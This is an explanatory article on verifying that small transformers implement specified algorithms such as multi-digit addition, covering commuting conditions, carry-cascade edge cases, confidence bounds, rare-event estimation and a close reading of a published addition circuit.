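# Verifying that a trained transformer implements a specified algorithm on every input

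## What does it mean for a transformer to implement an algorithm?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one using its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Verifying a transformer means establishing that it gives the right output on every input in a stated set. In a stricter sense, it also means establishing that the network produces that output by a method someone can write down. Researchers have attempted this mostly on small networks with narrow tasks, such as adding integers or closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark.

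A programmer writes the steps that ordinary software follows, but training a network produces only weights, so someone has to reconstruct the steps afterwards. This is the work of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in the field often study addition because the right answer is undisputed and schoolchildren learn an algorithm for it.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads symbols called tokens. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained networks to add five-digit numbers, with one token for each digit and each sign. A question such as 12345+67890= is twelve tokens long, and the network produces the six tokens of the answer from left to right.

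Every token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers that the field calls the residual stream. It starts out as a code for the token itself, and each layer of the network then adds something to it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write a layer as two additions:

$$H' = H + \mathrm{Attn}(H), \qquad H_{\text{next}} = H' + \mathrm{MLP}(H')$$

Here $H$ holds the vectors of all positions side by side. Attention mixes information across positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. In 12345+67890=, the leading digits 1 and 6 are six positions apart, so only attention can combine them.

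Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. At a given position, each head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and adds the result to the current position's stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) splits this into a query-key circuit, which determines which positions the head reads from, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it copies from them. Plotting the weights shows where a head reads from, but what it copies is harder to study because it is a dense vector whose entries need not correspond to anything a person can name, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out.

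After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the network's answer.

A circuit is the set of heads, MLP layers and connections that carry out a particular task in a network. Quirke and colleagues use the term "node" for a smaller unit, which is what one head or MLP layer computes at one token position. Finding the circuit for addition shows which parts of the network do the addition, but not which algorithm they implement.

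### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose someone announces that a network "does addition correctly, by carrying". That sentence bundles three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The output claim is that the network gives the right answers. It needs a specification, which states exactly which output is correct for each allowed input, and a declared domain, which is the set of inputs the claim covers. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, is unusually strict about both. His specification for closing quotation marks compares the network's scores for the single and double marks and ignores every other token. His largest check covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and he keeps a counterexample from outside that list to show that the claim does not extend to all prompts.

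The algorithm claim is that the stated method meets the specification. This claim does not depend on any network. For example, one can prove that column addition with carrying gives the right sum without referring to a transformer.

The implementation claim connects the two by linking the network's components to the algorithm's steps, which they carry out. If the implementation claim and the algorithm claim both hold over a domain, the output claim follows. But a network's perfect outputs and a correct algorithm for the same task give no reason to think that the network uses that algorithm. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams explained the same model on the same algorithmic task, and both explanations seemed valid even though their proposed mechanisms contradicted each other.

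A network can also implement an incorrect algorithm perfectly. Its errors are then exactly the algorithm's errors, so they can be predicted from the algorithm.

### The commuting condition

To make the implementation claim exact, one needs a translation between two vocabularies. The network has vectors. The algorithm has variables, such as "the sum of these two digits" or "the carry". Let $N_i$ be the network's $i$-th step, $A_i$ the algorithm's $i$-th step, and $t_i$ the rule that translates the network's state after step $i$ into the algorithm's variables. The condition is

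$$t_i(N_i(h)) = A_i(t_{i-1}(h))$$

for every state $h$ that inputs from the declared domain produce at that point. On the left, the network takes a step and someone translates the result. On the right, someone translates first and the algorithm takes the step. Both routes have to arrive at the same place, and mathematicians say of such a pair of routes that they commute. At the two ends the translation is fixed: it reads the input tokens as digits and the highest-scoring output token as the answer. If every step commutes, one can chain the equations from the first step to the last, and the network's answer must equal the algorithm's.

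*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser version, in which each equation must hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on inputs drawn from some distribution. It separately requires whole runs of steps to agree, because small errors can accumulate. Ten steps that each go wrong on 1% of inputs could together go wrong on 10%. A claim about every input needs the exact version, which leaves no errors to accumulate.

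*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets a still stronger condition, that the two routes must agree even after someone changes a value partway through the network's computation. This is the idea of causal abstraction, which researchers have turned into a method of testing circuits.

### A worked example: the carry bit

The smallest part of addition that involves a decision is computing the carry bit. For two digits $a$ and $b$, the carry bit is 1 if $a+b \ge 10$ and 0 otherwise. The declared domain has 100 inputs, of which 45 produce a carry. Two networks for this task are small enough to write down. Both have twenty input lines, ten for the possible values of $a$ and ten for those of $b$, and exactly two lines are on for any input.

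The threshold network has a single hidden unit. The line for digit 0 feeds it 0, the line for digit 1 feeds it 1, and so on up to 9, so the unit's value is $a+b$. The output subtracts 9.5 from this sum and indicates a carry if the result is positive.

The table network has 100 hidden units, one for each pair of digits. The unit for (3, 9) has value 1 when $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 9, and 0 otherwise. The output adds up the 45 units whose pairs should carry, subtracts 0.5, and again indicates a carry if the result is positive. The network has memorised which pairs carry and never adds $a$ to $b$.

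Run both on all 100 inputs and both get everything right. By their outputs alone, nobody could tell them apart.

We can now apply the commuting condition to two candidate algorithms. The first is "add the digits, then compare the sum with 10". In the threshold network the translation is trivial, since the hidden unit's value is the sum, and both steps commute on all 100 inputs. The second is "find the entry for this pair, then read off the stored bit". The table network carries this out, again with a trivial translation. The threshold network cannot, because its hidden unit takes only 19 different values, and seven different pairs, from (3, 9) to (9, 3), all produce the value 12. No translation can recover from a 12 which table entry the network is supposed to have looked up.

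The remaining combination, the table network and "add, then compare", is harder to judge. If we translate "the unit for (3, 9) is on" as "the sum is 12", and translate the other 99 units the same way, every step of the network matches the corresponding step of the algorithm. But the translation does the adding, because the network's units only record which pair came in.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network counts as implementing any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation may be. A claim of implementation is therefore informative only relative to a limit on translations, and anyone making the claim should state that limit. Many researchers allow only linear translations, such as weighted sums of unit values or a rotation of the vector space. Allowing some translation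 of this kind seems unavoidable. Geiger and colleagues describe a network, trained to compare pairs of objects, in which no grouping of individual units matched the algorithm's variables until the researchers rotated the space.

For the carry bit, restricting the readout to linear maps does not distinguish the two networks if we only read values off. The sum is also a linear function of the table network's units, with each unit weighted by the sum of its digits, such as 12 for (3, 9). We can distinguish the networks by changing the value of this readout and nothing else. Raising the sum from 9 to 10 should flip the answer, and raising it from 0 to 9 should not. The threshold network behaves this way. In the table network, the output is −0.5 before the change in both cases and responds in proportion to the size of the push, so if a push of one flipped the answer, a push of nine would too.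 The table network therefore fails the test, and we can say that the two networks implement different algorithms.

Even this stricter test can produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found linear translations that pass it on two-digit addition by joining directions that the network does not connect.

Trained networks show the same gap between outputs and mechanism. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks (an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time) to track whether a string of bits has held an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer, meaning that transplanting those units' values from one run into another changes the output accordingly more than 90% of the time. Ten networks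 needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Perfect accuracy therefore leaves the internal arrangement open, although the networks could still share an algorithm and spread the same variable over different numbers of units. Real networks may also be less clear-cut than the toy pair. Quirke and colleagues think that their addition networks handle individual digit pairs much like a lookup table, mapping "6" and "7" straight to "carry", and then combine the results by rule.

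### Four kinds of evidence

Testing a sample of inputs gives the weakest evidence. Suppose training left the table network with one wrong entry out of 100. It is 99% accurate, and fifty questions drawn at random will miss the error about 60% of the time. A sample can bound how often the network fails, with some stated confidence, but not where it fails. A single failed test, however, proves that the network does not implement the algorithm on every input. Ladner and Althoff note the same asymmetry for deliberate attacks, since a successful attack produces one bad input but a failed attack cannot rule out a worse one.

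Testing listed edge cases works better, if the list is good. An edge case is a rare kind of input that needs a step most inputs do not need or, more loosely, an input at a boundary. For the carry bit, a sensible tester would try the ten digit pairs that sum to 9 and the nine that sum to 10. Those 19 tests catch any misplaced threshold in a threshold network. In a table network, they leave 81 entries untested, and nothing about arithmetic suggests which of those might be wrong. Where a network is likely to fail depends on its mechanism as well as the task, so a tester needs to understand both to list all the edge cases.

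An exhaustive check runs the network on every input in the declared domain, so it proves or disproves the output claim over that domain. Somani's smallest tasks have only 128 inputs each, and he notes that brute force is enough there to show that the circuit's decisions match the reference program. The check establishes nothing about inputs outside the domain or, as the two carry networks show, about the implementation claim.

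The last method is proof, an argument from the weights that covers all inputs together. On a small finite domain, checking every input already proves the claim about outputs, and a cleverer argument adds no certainty. An argument from the weights is useful when the domain is too large to enumerate, infinite, or continuous, such as "every small disturbance of this internal vector". Even with a proof, the specification may not capture what anyone wanted. The proof may also concern an idealised network. Somani states that his proofs hold for exact arithmetic and not for the rounded arithmetic of the software that runs the model. A proof about behaviour also does not identify the mechanism. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that the proof-based methods so far certify the behaviour of a model or of a circuit found in it, without showing that the circuit is the only candidate.

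This order also applies to the implementation claim, because one can check the commuting condition on a sample, on edge cases, on every input, or by proof. Palumbo and colleagues check theirs on a sample and report confidence intervals. When Quirke and colleagues call a circuit "verified", they mean that experiments support its causal role, and their known-good standard is based on tests, not proof. Readers therefore need to check which claim "verified" refers to and what kind of evidence supports it.

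### Why look inside at all?

For the carry bit, enumerating every input settles the output claim, so the implementation is only a matter of curiosity. But the number of inputs grows fast as the numbers being added get longer. There are ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and Quirke and colleagues suggest that exhaustive testing may be infeasible at that size. That is arguable, since a machine checking a million sums a second would finish in under three hours. They also trained networks on ten-digit numbers, however, and the same machine would need about three million years to check every pair.

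Knowing a network's mechanism can let us verify it on every input without testing every input. Suppose the carry task uses numbers from 0 to 999 and a threshold of 1,000, which gives a million input pairs. If we know that a network is a threshold network, we can show that it is right on all of them by checking its weights and threshold. Each of the 2,000 input weights must equal the number it represents, and the threshold must lie between 999 and 1,000. This takes about two thousand checks instead of a million. A table network would still need a million checks, because each of its entries could be wrong independently of the others.

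Geiger and colleagues argue more broadly that if there is evidence a model has internalised a concrete algorithm, we can have some confidence that it will handle instances nobody has observed. Their condition is that the network must convert the new input into the form the algorithm works on. If the threshold network is given a new symbol worth ten, it will treat all 21 new pairs correctly as long as the two new input lines carry the weight 10. With any other weights, the answers can be wrong even though the algorithm downstream is as sound as before.

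They also raise a worry that applies to most of the evidence in this field. Researchers usually locate an algorithm's variables by experimenting on some set of inputs, and the network may realise those variables only on similar inputs. If a head copies the right digit in ten thousand sampled runs, the claim that it always does so is an extrapolation, and any conclusion about untested sums that relies on that claim is no more certain. The argument about the 2,000 weights avoids this problem because the weights are the same for every input.

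## Why does a high test score not show that rare cases are handled?

Nobody can test a network on every pair of ten-digit numbers, so researchers use a random sample, often of a million questions. The sample may contain no hard questions, and for addition we can calculate the exact probability of that.

### How rare is a long carry?

Suppose we draw every digit of two n-digit numbers uniformly at random. As in the carry-bit example, 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs produce a carry by themselves. The ten pairs that sum to exactly 9 are harder to handle, because they produce a carry only if they receive one. A carry that runs through one or more of these pairs is called a carry cascade. In 55555+44446, the units sum to 11 and the carry runs through four 9s to give 100001, so the leading 1 depends on the units digits.

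A cascade runs the full length of the sum if the units pair carries (probability 0.45) and each of the other n−1 pairs sums to 9 (probability 0.1 each):

$$P_n = 0.45 \times 0.1^{\,n-1}$$

| Digits | Share of questions with a full-length cascade | Expected number in a million random questions | Chance that the million include at least one | Accuracy of a network that fails all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
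| 5 | 0.0045% | 45 | nearly 100% | 99.9955% |
| 6 | 0.00045% | 4.5 | 99% | 99.99955% |
| 7 | 4.5 in ten million | 0.45 | 36% | 99.999955% |
| 10 | 4.5 in ten billion | 0.00045 | 0.045% | 99.999999955% |

The known-good standard of Quirke, Neo and Barez requires 99.9999% accuracy. When adding numbers of seven or more digits, a network can meet that standard while failing every full-length carry cascade. Failures on shorter cascades are not much easier to catch. For example, a ten-digit network that fails whenever a carry must pass through seven or more consecutive digit pairs that sum to 9 would get about 1.35 questions in ten million wrong. It would have an 87% chance of answering a million random questions without an error.

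Published frequencies for these cases differ, partly because people count different things. The 0.0045% in the table covers 450,000 of the ten billion five-digit questions. The 2024 version of the paper by Quirke and colleagues gives 0.002%, or 200,000 questions, which must be either a narrower class or a rough estimate. (Counting only the sums that come to exactly 100,000 gives 99,999 questions, or 0.001%.)

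In a later version, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke and colleagues put the "deepest-cascade class" for ten digits at about 3 in 10,000, some 700,000 times the figure in the table. Their figure is close to $0.45^{10}$, the chance that all ten pairs sum to 10 or more without an incoming carry. If that is what they counted, their class is different from the one in the table. The sum 9999999999+9999999999 has ten carries but no cascade, because each carry depends only on the neighbouring pair. A random test would contain hundreds of such sums and still give no evidence about long cascades.

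### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a network answers N random questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is $(1-p)^N$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest error rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A million correct answers with no errors therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about three in a million. They don't show that it is below one in a million, because a network with exactly that error rate would still answer all million inputs correctly 37% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million correct answers with no errors.

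For the networks that made no mistakes in a million questions, Quirke and colleagues report an upper limit of 3.69 mistakes per million. They use a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end, so the limit is −ln 0.025 ≈ 3.69.

An error rate of three in a million still allows up to 30,000 wrong answers over all five-digit questions. The bound also holds only for questions sampled the same way as the test questions. If users ask for 99999+1 more often than random sampling would produce it, they could see a much higher error rate.

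### Testing by class

A tester can cover rare cases by dividing the inputs into classes according to the computation they need, then testing each class separately. For ten-digit addition, the classes could be based on the longest run of digit pairs summing to 9 that any carry passes through, from zero pairs to nine. The tester can easily generate a question with a run of nine by choosing one of the 45 pairs of units digits that produce a carry, then one of the ten pairs that sum to 9 for every other position. Random sampling would need about two billion questions on average to produce one like this.

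The 3/N rule then applies within each class, so if the model answers 3,000 sums in a class correctly, its error rate there is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For the bounds on all ten classes to hold at once with that confidence, the rule becomes 5.3/N. Some classes are small enough to test every sum. At a million sums a second, the 450,000 full-length cascades for five digits take half a second, and the 45 billion for ten digits take twelve and a half hours.

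Scoring by class can also reveal what a network is doing wrong. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), an earlier paper by Quirke and Barez, breaks down the training loss of a one-layer model by answer digit and by type of question. The model could carry from one digit pair to the next but failed when the carry cascaded through two or more digits. For example, it gave 0901 for 555+446. When Quirke and colleagues reproduced the model for five digits, it got 12,621 questions in a million wrong. A carry passes through two or more digit pairs that sum to 9 in 13,500 of every million random five-digit sums. This one missing step could therefore account for nearly all of the errors, which the overall accuracy of 98.7% would not reveal.

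The method's weakness is that the list of classes comes from the tester's idea of the task. Long carries are on the list because anyone who has learned column addition knows about them, but a network can also have failure classes of its own, such as a wrong entry in the table network. Testers can also overlook a class that is obvious in hindsight. An early subtraction model from Quirke and colleagues answered −000000 instead of +000000 when the two numbers were identical. With six-digit numbers, identical pairs make up one question in a million, so a test of a million random questions would miss the error more than a third of the time.

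### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU, an architecture older than the transformer, shows both failures that a tester would expect and failures that nobody would. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced it and reported that it could add and multiply binary numbers much longer than those in its training data. It passes the input through the same few layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer inputs, and each layer combines only neighbouring positions.

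Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested addition more closely. Their trained models got more than 99% of random sums right on numbers much longer than those in training, even when one wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure. But on sums chosen to have long carries, the binary models typically failed once a carry had to travel more than about 20 places, and most decimal models failed after 6. The chance that a carry travels k places is $2^{-k}$ in binary and $10^{-k}$ in decimal, so a carry that reaches either limit has a chance of about one in a million. It looks as if the networks learned to carry only about as far as random training examples required.

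Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit but did not remove it. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in them could be longer than 20. Models trained on this data usually handled a carry of length 20 but not one of length 30.

They also trained a decimal addition model from 1,121 random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each model began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the models, this length was 7 to 9 digits. Another 5.5% lasted to at least 33 digits, and the best one reached 112. Random testing would hardly distinguish these models, because even in a 100-digit sum, the chance that some carry must pass through eight or more 9s is about four in ten million.

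The failures in multiplication were harder to predict. One model could multiply 2 by 2 but gave a long string of nonsense digits when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. It multiplied 3 by 3 correctly with the same padding. Another model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded this way. All the models failed on long carries, which a tester could have predicted from the task, but models with different starting points failed on different padded pairs.

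Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, cite the Neural GPU as the reason for using two measures of the longest input their networks can handle. The first requires a network to be correct on all ten randomly chosen pairs of numbers of a given length. The second also requires it to be correct on every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 777…7+444…4.

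However, the second list has a gap as a test of addition. In a sum of two repeated-digit numbers of equal length, every column has the same total. Either every column carries by itself or no carry starts, so none of these sums contains a cascade. This may matter less for their networks than for a Neural GPU, because their networks process the digits one at a time and can hold the carry in memory. Besides testing the trained networks, they extract a finite-state machine from them and prove that it follows the intended algorithm. Extending the proof to the networks themselves requires further assumptions, which they support by experiment.

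### Attention glitches

The second case concerns transformers, on a task even simpler than addition. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained networks to remember one bit. The input is a series of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" means store the bit, "ignore" means disregard it, and after "read" the network has to produce the most recently stored bit. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this perfectly.

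In the training sequences, 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and the rest were split evenly between "write" and "read". Transformers could appear to have learned the task perfectly when tested on new sequences of the same kind. Liu and colleagues then changed the proportion of "ignore" instructions to 98% in sparse sequences and 10% in dense ones. All of these sequences could have occurred in training, but some would have been very rare. For example, the chance of going 100 instructions without a "write" is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, at the training proportions, compared with 37% in the sparse sequences.

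The transformers made scattered errors on both kinds, and Liu and colleagues named these errors attention glitches. The error rate varied from one starting point to another and even during a single training run. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs when trained on a twentieth of the data.

Errors on dense sequences are more instructive for a tester because they are harder to predict. Sparse sequences test whether a network can remember a bit for a long time, which is expected to be hard. In a dense sequence the right bit is usually only a few steps back, yet the networks still sometimes retrieved the wrong one. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention weights can spread too thinly over a long sequence, and that a head that does concentrate its attention can focus on the wrong "write". In one small model, a head focused on an early "write" after later ones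 had replaced it.

They then trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to remove the errors. Larger networks and more data of the same kind helped somewhat. Some changes to training, such as penalising diffuse attention, cut the errors by a factor of ten or more, but none of these changes removed them reliably. Adding the rare sequences to the training data worked best by far, but even then only 6 of 25 runs showed no errors. Each evaluation covered a little over 300,000 predictions. If we treat these as independent, then by the 3/N rule those six networks could still have an error rate of up to about one in 100,000 on the sequences tested. This method also works only for rare sequences that someone has thought to include.

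### Estimating rates too low to sample

Some researchers try to estimate the failure rate without a list of classes. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate the probability that a network produces a particular token when its inputs come from a stated distribution. If that probability is far below 1/n, n random samples almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true value is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

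Their first approach is importance sampling. It draws inputs from a different distribution q, in which the rare event is common, and corrects for the change by weighting each input by how much likelier it was under the original distribution p:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event at } x]\right]$$

Suppose a ten-digit adder fails every full-length cascade, and half of our 2,000 test questions are such cascades. Each failure gets a weight of about 9 in ten billion, so a thousand failures in 2,000 questions give an estimated failure rate of 4.5 in ten billion. This estimate is correct, and the test runs in an instant.

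That example relied on our already knowing where to look. Wu and Hilton's methods have to find a good q without that knowledge, using gradients that indicate which input tokens raise the score of the target output. The simpler method adjusts each position independently, so it would probably struggle with cascades, which depend on two digits summing to 9 and not on either digit alone. A second method takes a random walk through whole inputs and can pick up such combinations. Either method returns zero if it finds no inputs that trigger the event.

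The alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need to find any inputs that produce the target token. Its best version records the network's final internal vectors on n ordinary inputs and splits each vector into two parts. It then treats the parts as independent, combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial vectors, and counts how many of those would produce the target token.

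Wu and Hilton compared the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the network. To get the true values, they ran the network on about 4.3 billion random inputs, though a token with probability $10^{-9}$ would appear only about four times in that many runs. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did better. The methods estimated the probability of a fixed output token. Estimating the probability of a wrong sum is slightly different, because which output counts as wrong depends on the question.

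*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses two weaknesses in this work. Importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The recombination method tends to overestimate, because the two parts of the vector are uncorrelated but not independent.

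Their own estimator splits a rare event into a sequence of less rare ones, much as the cascade probability splits into one factor of 0.45 and several factors of 0.1. It starts with a population of internal vectors and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then makes varied copies of the vectors it kept and repeats the selection with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

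When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the splitting method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it errs toward overestimating, which someone certifying a network would probably prefer. The splitting method draws its vectors from a fitted approximation of the network's real ones, so its estimate can be off if the fit is poor in the region that matters. Because it searches among internal vectors, it can give an estimate of one failure in a billion inputs without producing an input that fails.

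## How was an addition transformer declared fully verified?

In 2024 Quirke, Neo and Barez announced that they had fully verified a transformer that adds integers, based on experiments rather than proof. They called a network "known-good" if researchers understood its circuits, had identified every edge case and tested the network on each, and the network answered at least 99.9999% of questions correctly. The work built on a smaller network that could not handle long carries.

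### The one-layer network

For *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez trained a one-layer network with three attention heads on about 1.8 million of the ten billion five-digit addition questions. The network has to give the highest digit of the answer first, so it cannot work from the units upward the way a person does on paper.

We number the digit pairs from 0 (the units) to 4 (the ten-thousands) and the answer digits from A0 to A5. The leading digit, A5, is 1 if the sum reaches 100,000 and 0 otherwise.

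When Quirke and Barez plotted the attention weights, they found that each head starts at the equals sign and attends to one digit pair per step, from the highest pair to the lowest. The three heads are one step out of phase, so at each step the network has the digits of three neighbouring pairs. They then overwrote the network's internal vectors at one token position at a time. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stayed at 0.07 for each of the first eleven positions but rose to between 0.32 and 1.18 for each of the next six. The network therefore does all its adding in six steps. Each step seems to produce one answer digit, because disabling the heads at a single step usually made only one of the six digits wrong.

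For a middle digit such as A3, the thousands, Quirke and Barez propose this division of labour:

- One head adds the thousands pair and ignores any carry, which gives ten possible values.
- Another head looks at the hundreds pair and distinguishes three cases: the pair carries, sums to exactly 9, or does neither.
- The remaining head checks whether the tens pair carries.
- The MLP combines the three results into the answer digit.

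The evidence for the first of these is good. On questions that need no carry, knocking out that head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while knocking out either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The evidence for the MLP is much weaker. Quirke and Barez suggest that it has memorised the right digit for each of the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations of results, but they say they have not proven this by experiment.

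Quirke and Barez's account predicts how the network fails. The network uses only three digit pairs for A3, and a carry that passes from the units through the tens and hundreds starts outside them. Quirke and Barez found high loss on such cascades.

The prediction is less exact than it looks, though. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* includes pseudocode for the algorithm, and working through it by hand for 555+446 gives 0001. The right answer is 1001, and Quirke and Barez report that the network answers 0901. The network apparently missed a carry into the hundreds digit that passes through a single column that sums to 9, which the pseudocode handles. If 0901 is a recorded output and not just an illustration, the network does not implement the pseudocode exactly.

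The pseudocode also returns only as many digits as the question has, so for five-digit numbers it never produces A5. Quirke and Barez acknowledge this gap, saying that the network treats the top digits differently, using all three heads at the equals sign, and that they have not worked out the details. In the preprint abstract of *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, they "reveal" how the network divides up the task, but in the abstract ICLR published in 2024, they write more cautiously that their findings suggest it.

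*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), a separate analysis of five-digit addition, describes the same limit. Each head concentrates on three adjacent digits, which is too few for a cascading carry. According to the paper, transformers with more than three heads add effectively, but Quirke and colleagues tried four and five heads in a single layer and saw no reduction in loss. The two results may concern different networks, or "effectively" may mean a good overall score, which a network can get without handling cascades.

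### What the second layer changed

Before adding a second layer, Quirke and colleagues tried other ways to reduce the one-layer network's loss. Putting more long carries into the training data made the network learn faster but did not reduce its final loss. Spelling out "equals" in place of the equals sign, which gave the network more steps before its first answer digit, did not help either. Two layers with two heads each were also not enough, and the smallest network that reduced the loss substantially had two layers with three heads each.

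A second layer helps because it can read results that the first layer computed at other positions, such as whether the tens pair carries. Heads in the first layer can read only the tokens themselves, so a one-layer network has to gather everything it needs for an answer digit in one step, directly from the digits. This is possible in principle, since a head could weight each digit by its place value and the MLP could compare the total with a threshold, but training did not produce such a solution.

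They also changed the training data, leaving 40% of the questions random and enriching the other 60% with edge cases, mainly by altering some digits of one number so that more digit pairs summed to 9. Training took up to an hour on a single modest graphics processor.

The later versions of their paper give failure counts for fifteen two-layer networks trained only on addition:

| Digits | Networks | Wrong answers per million questions |
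|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 and 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2, 0, 0 and 0 |
| 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 1 each | 0 for each |
| 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 199 |
| 15 | 1 | 10 |

The one-layer network got 12,621 wrong, so this is a large improvement. Ten of the fifteen networks reach 99.9999% on the sample, though a million questions are too few to confirm that rate. The table also shows that accuracy depends on the training run. The six-digit network with two errors trained for 15,000 steps, while a network with the same random starting point trained for 40,000 steps and made no errors.

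### Four sub-tasks

Quirke and colleagues describe the algorithm with four sub-tasks. Write $D_n$ and $D'_n$ for the two digits in pair $n$.

- **SA**, or base add, is the sum of the pair without any carry: $(D_n + D'_n) \bmod 10$.
- **SC** is the carry bit of the pair by itself.
- **ST** sorts the pair into one of three cases. A sum of 10 or more is a definite carry, a sum of 9 is a possible carry, and a sum of 8 or less is no carry.
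- **SV** is the resolved carry: 1 if pair $n$ really does pass a carry upward once everything below it has been taken into account.

A possible carry becomes a real one only if a carry arrives from below, so

$$SV_n = 1 \ \text{ if } ST_n \text{ is definite, or if } ST_n \text{ is possible and } SV_{n-1} = 1,$$

and $SV_n = 0$ otherwise. Nothing comes in below the units, so $SV_{-1}$ is 0. Each answer digit is then $A_n = (SA_n + SV_{n-1}) \bmod 10$, and the leading digit of a five-digit sum is simply $SV_4$.

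Here is 44444+55556, which comes to 100000:

| Pair | Digits | SA | SC | ST | SV | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 4+6 | 0 | 1 | definite | 1 | A0 = 0 |
| 1 | 4+5 | 9 | 0 | possible | 1 | A1 = (9+1) mod 10 = 0 |
| 2 | 4+5 | 9 | 0 | possible | 1 | A2 = (9+1) mod 10 = 0 |
| 3 | 4+5 | 9 | 0 | possible | 1 | A3 = (9+1) mod 10 = 0 |
| 4 | 4+5 | 9 | 0 | possible | 1 | A4 = (9+1) mod 10 = 0 |
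| leading digit | | | | | | A5 = SV of pair 4 = 1 |

All six answer digits depend on the units digit of the second number. Only the units pair carries by itself, but that carry makes the other four pairs carry too. If the second number were 55555, the units would sum to 9, no pair would carry, and the answer would be 099999.

This is why the first answer digit, A5, is the hardest. The network has to produce it at the equals sign, immediately after the last units digit, and by then it must have resolved the carry through every pair. A0 comes five steps later and depends only on the units.

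*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) compares small transformers trained to add numbers of up to three digits, with the answer written either in the usual order or backwards. With reversed answers, the network abruptly learned to add perfectly at around 2,500 training examples. With answers in the usual order, it did worse even with more examples. The paper's explanation is that a network writing the highest digit first has to learn a global algorithm that takes in all the digits, while one writing the units first can work column by column.

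The formula for SV is ordinary column addition when applied from the units column upward, so showing that it is correct requires no experiment. Quirke and colleagues also tested a Python version on a million sums, and it made no errors.

### Problems with the printed definitions

For a claim of full verification, the definitions should be exact, and some of the printed ones are not. As printed in 2024, the definition of ST appears to leave out pairs that sum to exactly 8. Nine of the 100 possible digit pairs do, from 0+8 to 8+0. They clearly belong with "no carry", and the omission has no effect on a trained network. An automatic checker given the printed definition would stop at 4+4, however. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* has slips of a similar kind: an appendix gives four sums as examples of rare cascades, and all four have the wrong answer. (54321+45679 is 100,000, not 1,000,000.)

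Quirke and colleagues call the rule for combining carries TriAdd. It takes the ST value of one digit pair and the result from the pairs below it. It gives a carry if the higher pair has a definite carry, or if the higher pair has a possible carry and the lower pairs produce one. Otherwise it gives no carry.

This rule is correct when applied from the units upward. If pairs 0 and 1 both sum to 9, it gives "no carry", which is right because no carry can enter the units.

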